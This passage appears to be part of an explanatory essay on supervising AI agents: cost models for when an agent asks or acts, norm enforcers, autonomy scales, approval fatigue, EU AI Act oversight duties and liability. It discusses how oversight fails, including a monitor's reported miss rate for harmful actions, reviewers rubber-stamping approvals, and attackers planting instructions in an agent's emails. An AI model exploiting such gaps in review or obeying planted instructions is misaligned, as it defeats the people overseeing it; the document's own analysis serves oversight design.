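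Suppose the user's decision is worth 20, Friday's guess is worth 10, and the user has a 0.2 chance of replying in any given minute. Waiting another minute then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the waiting colleagues lose 0.5 in the first minute, 1 in the second, 1.5 in the third and 2.5 in the fourth, Friday should wait three minutes and then decide. Now suppose Friday can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes for a single loss of 3, with no further loss from waiting. The probability that the user replies within that time is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. The expected gain is about 9.6, well above the loss of 3, so postponing is much better than guessing.

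The new Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings and never repeated the four mistakes. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Fridays usually made at least half of those changes on their own. Their remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users began arriving early in case their Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. These results come from one research group that included the system's designers, but six months of daily use is still better evidence than most work on this subject has.

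Users could also set rules that overrode the calculation. Some barred their Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user could stop it from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. If the rules forbade every action in some situation, Friday avoided any step that might lead to that situation.

The drone with the defibrillator could also use such a strategy by asking the controller, waiting 20 seconds, and then taking the detour. The Friday system, however, treated any reply from the user as correct. That is reasonable when people are asked whether they will be late, but much less so when they are asked to approve a fortieth shell command in one morning.

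### Asking or acting

The decision to ask a person is easier to understand for a single action with no delay. Suppose the action has a probability of 0.001 of violating a policy, and a violation would cost 5,000. Interrupting a person costs 2, and the person always spots a violation.

| Choice | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|
| Ask a person | 2 |
| Act alone, with no enforcer | 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 |
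| Act alone, with an enforcer that stops nine violations in ten | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |

An agent that should ask before acting when there is no enforcer can act alone when there is one, because the remaining risk no longer justifies interrupting someone. Enforcement can therefore widen an agent's autonomy as well as narrow it, since blocking some actions removes a reason for someone to supervise the rest.

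For a violation with probability *p* and cost *L*, an enforcer that stops a share *e* of violations, and an interruption that costs *c*, the agent should act alone if

$$(1 - e)\,p\,L < c$$

In this example, any enforcer that stops more than 60% of violations is good enough for the agent to act without asking. An enforcer that also blocks harmless actions must stop more. If it blocks 5% of them, and each wrongful block counts as a loss of 10, the average loss per action rises by about 0.5. The total is then 1, still below the 2 for asking. If it blocks 20% of them, the total is about 2.5, and the agent should go back to asking.

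The answer also depends heavily on *p*, which is usually the least certain number.

| True probability of a violation | Cost of acting alone | Cost with the enforcer | Cheapest choice with the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Act alone |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.5 | Act alone |
| 0.004 | 20 | 2 | Either |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5 | Ask |

If the operator believes that *p* is 0.001 and it is really 0.01, the agent will act alone when it should ask. Over 10,000 actions, the expected cost of acting alone would be 50,000, compared with 20,000 for asking every time. The enforcer gives the operator some protection against this mistake because it raises the value of *p* above which the agent should ask from 0.0004 to 0.004.

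Testing can show whether *p* is below that threshold, but an operator needs about 750 runs without an attempted violation to be reasonably sure that *p* is below 0.004, by the same formula that gives the upper limits for small test sets. When attackers can plant instructions in the agent's emails, the probability of a violation depends on how hard they try, so no number of test runs without an attempted violation can establish it.

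The calculation is also unreliable for disasters. If the violation would be a collision with a rescue helicopter, the operator should block the action or ask a person, even if the average looks small.

### Is a constrained agent still autonomous?

Norm-based controllers regulate an agent's behaviour from outside and leave its reasoning alone. Researchers who work on them have tried to answer the objection that an agent isn't autonomous if somebody else's software can veto everything it does. *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017) gives a practical reason for regulating from outside: companies that make self-driving cars are unlikely to share their source code, so a road authority has to regulate what the cars do. Testerink describes controllers for both regimentation and sanctions.

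Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, say that enforcement at runtime can coordinate agents "without limiting the agents' autonomy". For sanctions, this is true in a narrow sense, since a car that is willing to pay the fine can still speed. But if the fine is more than any car would pay, as the highest sanction was on Dell'Anna's simulated ring road, cars have no practical freedom to speed.

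A constraint takes away some choices and leaves the agent to make the others. Suppose a drone has 40 possible routes and the enforcer blocks the six that cross a hospital's airspace. The drone can still choose freely among the other 34. If it could use all 40 but needed an operator's approval for each flight, it would have more options but make none of the final decisions. Permissiveness, the amount of compliant behaviour that an enforcer leaves open, measures the agent's range of options but not its freedom to decide without approval, which depends on how often a person has to step in.

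The objection does have force against constraints that restrict an agent more than the norm does. Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012) criticise designs that enforce norms by limiting which plans an agent may consider. They argue that this interferes with the agent's reasoning and reduces its autonomy more than the norms require. For example, a developer might delete every route over the heron colony from the drone's planner. The norm applies only in the breeding season, so the drone would lose routes that are legal in November. An enforcer that checks the date would block them only during that season.

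### Levels of autonomy

Several groups have proposed scales for how much an agent decides alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who decides |
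|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent acts on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, faces a high risk or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can read its logs or switch it off |

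*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. That fits the ask-or-act calculation, because an agent that seldom asks needs something else to catch its mistakes.

No scale for agent autonomy has become standard. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) uses five levels, 0 to 4. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out two scales on which "consultant" has nearly opposite meanings. On one, the AI is a consultant that helps when a person asks, while on the other, the user is the consultant and the agent does most of the work. A contract for "consultant-level autonomy" could therefore mean either.

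The sources also disagree about whether any agent is fully autonomous yet. *Defining AI Agents* says that none in operation are, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* puts two research systems at level 5, the highest: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which writes research papers. Both can be right, because a level describes how much control a person has handed over, not how capable the agent is, and even a simple program can be left unsupervised in a video game.

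For this reason, a single level for a whole agent is too coarse. The insurance company's agent could safely look up a garage's opening hours without supervision, but it should ask before it emails a customer's data, and a person should probably make the decision to reject a claim. Policies on individual actions can make these distinctions, and the level then summarizes those policies.

### Approving the routine and referring the rest

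*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that checks each action against three sets of rules before the agent takes it. Each set returns a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the system applies the strictest of the three. The first set covers what the agent has authority to do, the second holds its owner's instructions, and the third describes what the action does on the website or service where it takes place, including whether anyone can undo it.

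Suppose an agent has authority to issue refunds of up to $500, and its owner wants to review any refund above $200. If the shop's own rules don't block them, a $50 refund goes through automatically and a $300 refund waits for the owner. A $600 refund fails, and the owner can't raise the $500 limit by approving a particular refund. This is a sensible safeguard because it limits the damage from a hurried approval. Kaul and colleagues say that AgentBound, a proposed framework, isn't designed to defend against prompt injection, so an operator would need other protection against that.

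Existing products make a similar split. In Anthropic's Claude Code, users can approve commands one at a time, approve everything in advance, or let Auto Mode's language model review commands. If Auto Mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over the review.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reviewer missed 17% of harmful actions in a small set of real cases and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. A reviewer that stops 83% of violations would exceed the 60% threshold in the ask-or-act example. But these are the developer's own figures, and Sistla and colleagues found far more false alarms on one of their benchmarks.

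### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic built Auto Mode partly because users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. That rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the requests, because attentive users would also have approved that many if at least 93% were harmless. To measure fatigue, a researcher would have to mix in some harmful requests and count how many of the harmful ones users approved.

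*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise code changes, which are easy to reverse, but a bad way to supervise payments, because the money has already been sent by the time the user notices a problem.

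The evidence that people tire of warnings is stronger in medicine. In a review of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so many of the overrides were correct. But a doctor who has dismissed 50 useless alerts may dismiss the next one just as quickly, even if it is relevant.

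Fatigue changes the ask-or-act calculation, which assumed that the person always spots a violation. If the person spots only a share *h*, then without an enforcer asking costs

$$c + (1 - h)\,p\,L = 2 + 5\,(1 - h)$$

If the reviewer spots half of the violations, the loss is 4.5, only slightly less than the loss of 5 when the agent acts alone. If *h* falls below 0.4, asking is worse than not asking, because the operator bears the interruptions and still suffers most of the harm. Frequent requests can themselves lower *h*, because people read less carefully when the agent asks more often.

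An enforcer reduces the number of actions a person has to review. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. A person who reviews them all will see about one harmful action every five days, among 999 harmless ones. If an enforcer allows the routine actions and refers 5% to the person, the person reviews ten a day. If these include all the harmful ones, one in 50 is harmful, and the person has 20 times as long to look at each. But no one will review a harmful action that the enforcer has classified as routine.

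*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open question for agents at level 4. An operator can at least measure the problem by occasionally adding a harmless test request that the person should refuse. If people keep approving these requests, the operator should stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

### What the EU AI Act requires

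Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The Act requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

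The Act requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a person does not necessarily have to approve every action. An enforcer that handles routine actions, refers doubtful ones to a person and has a working stop button could well comply. An approval screen that nobody reads might not, because the oversight must be effective.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Developers and users must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The logs must help people recognise risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act doesn't require signed records like those AgentBound produces.

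These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Until the relevant date, a company can release a high-risk agent in the EU without meeting them.

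Many agents will never have to meet the oversight and logging requirements for high-risk systems. A program that screens job applicants is high-risk, so a company that added a fairness shield to one would need oversight and logs for the combined system. The insurance company's agent for car claims probably isn't on the high-risk list. Drones and cars are mostly covered by aviation and vehicle law, which has its own rules on when a person can override the machine.

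### Who answers when an enforcer errs?

An enforcer can err by allowing a violation or by blocking an action it should have allowed. Suppose the drone flies over the heron colony because the enforcer's map is out of date. The operator chose the map, another company drew it, a third company wrote the enforcer, and an employee may have approved the flight. Most countries have no specific law for this situation, so a court would apply the general rules on negligence and defective products.

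Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, explains why negligence is difficult to prove when an agent causes harm. A claimant usually has to identify a harm, show who was responsible, and prove that reasonable care would have prevented it. Agents make each step harder because many companies contribute to them and their behaviour is hard to predict. The brief proposes that liability should depend on who controls the agent. Users would remain largely responsible at its two lowest levels of autonomy. Responsibility would start to move towards developers at the third and fourth levels, and they would bear most of it at the fifth.

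British law on self-driving cars is the model for this. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat isn't criminally liable for the way the car drives itself, and the company behind the technology is responsible instead. Under an earlier act, from 2018, the insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. This helps victims because they don't have to work out which company made the mistake.

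Linking liability to control works well when control is real, but an approval button can exaggerate how much control the user had. If a developer can pass responsibility to the user by asking for approval, it has a reason to ask about everything, and the user will then read less of what they approve. Courts should consider whether the person had the time and information to refuse. Someone whom an operator asks to approve 200 actions a day will often lack one or the other.

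The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, will make some of these claims easier. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if the victim can't prove carelessness. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, which are often the only harm a wrongful block does. A farmer who loses a day's harvest because an enforcer misread a sensor would usually have to rely on a contract or a warranty.

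In any of these disputes, the outcome may depend on the enforcer's records. Interface recommends mandatory logs of agents' decisions, partly so that courts can tell who was in control. A useful record would include the policy version, the facts the enforcer relied on and the name of anyone who approved the action. AgentBound's signed receipts identify the exact version of each rule behind a decision, so an outsider can rerun the decision. The enforcer probably malfunctioned if the result is different; otherwise, either the rule or the facts were wrong, and the claim should go to whoever supplied them.
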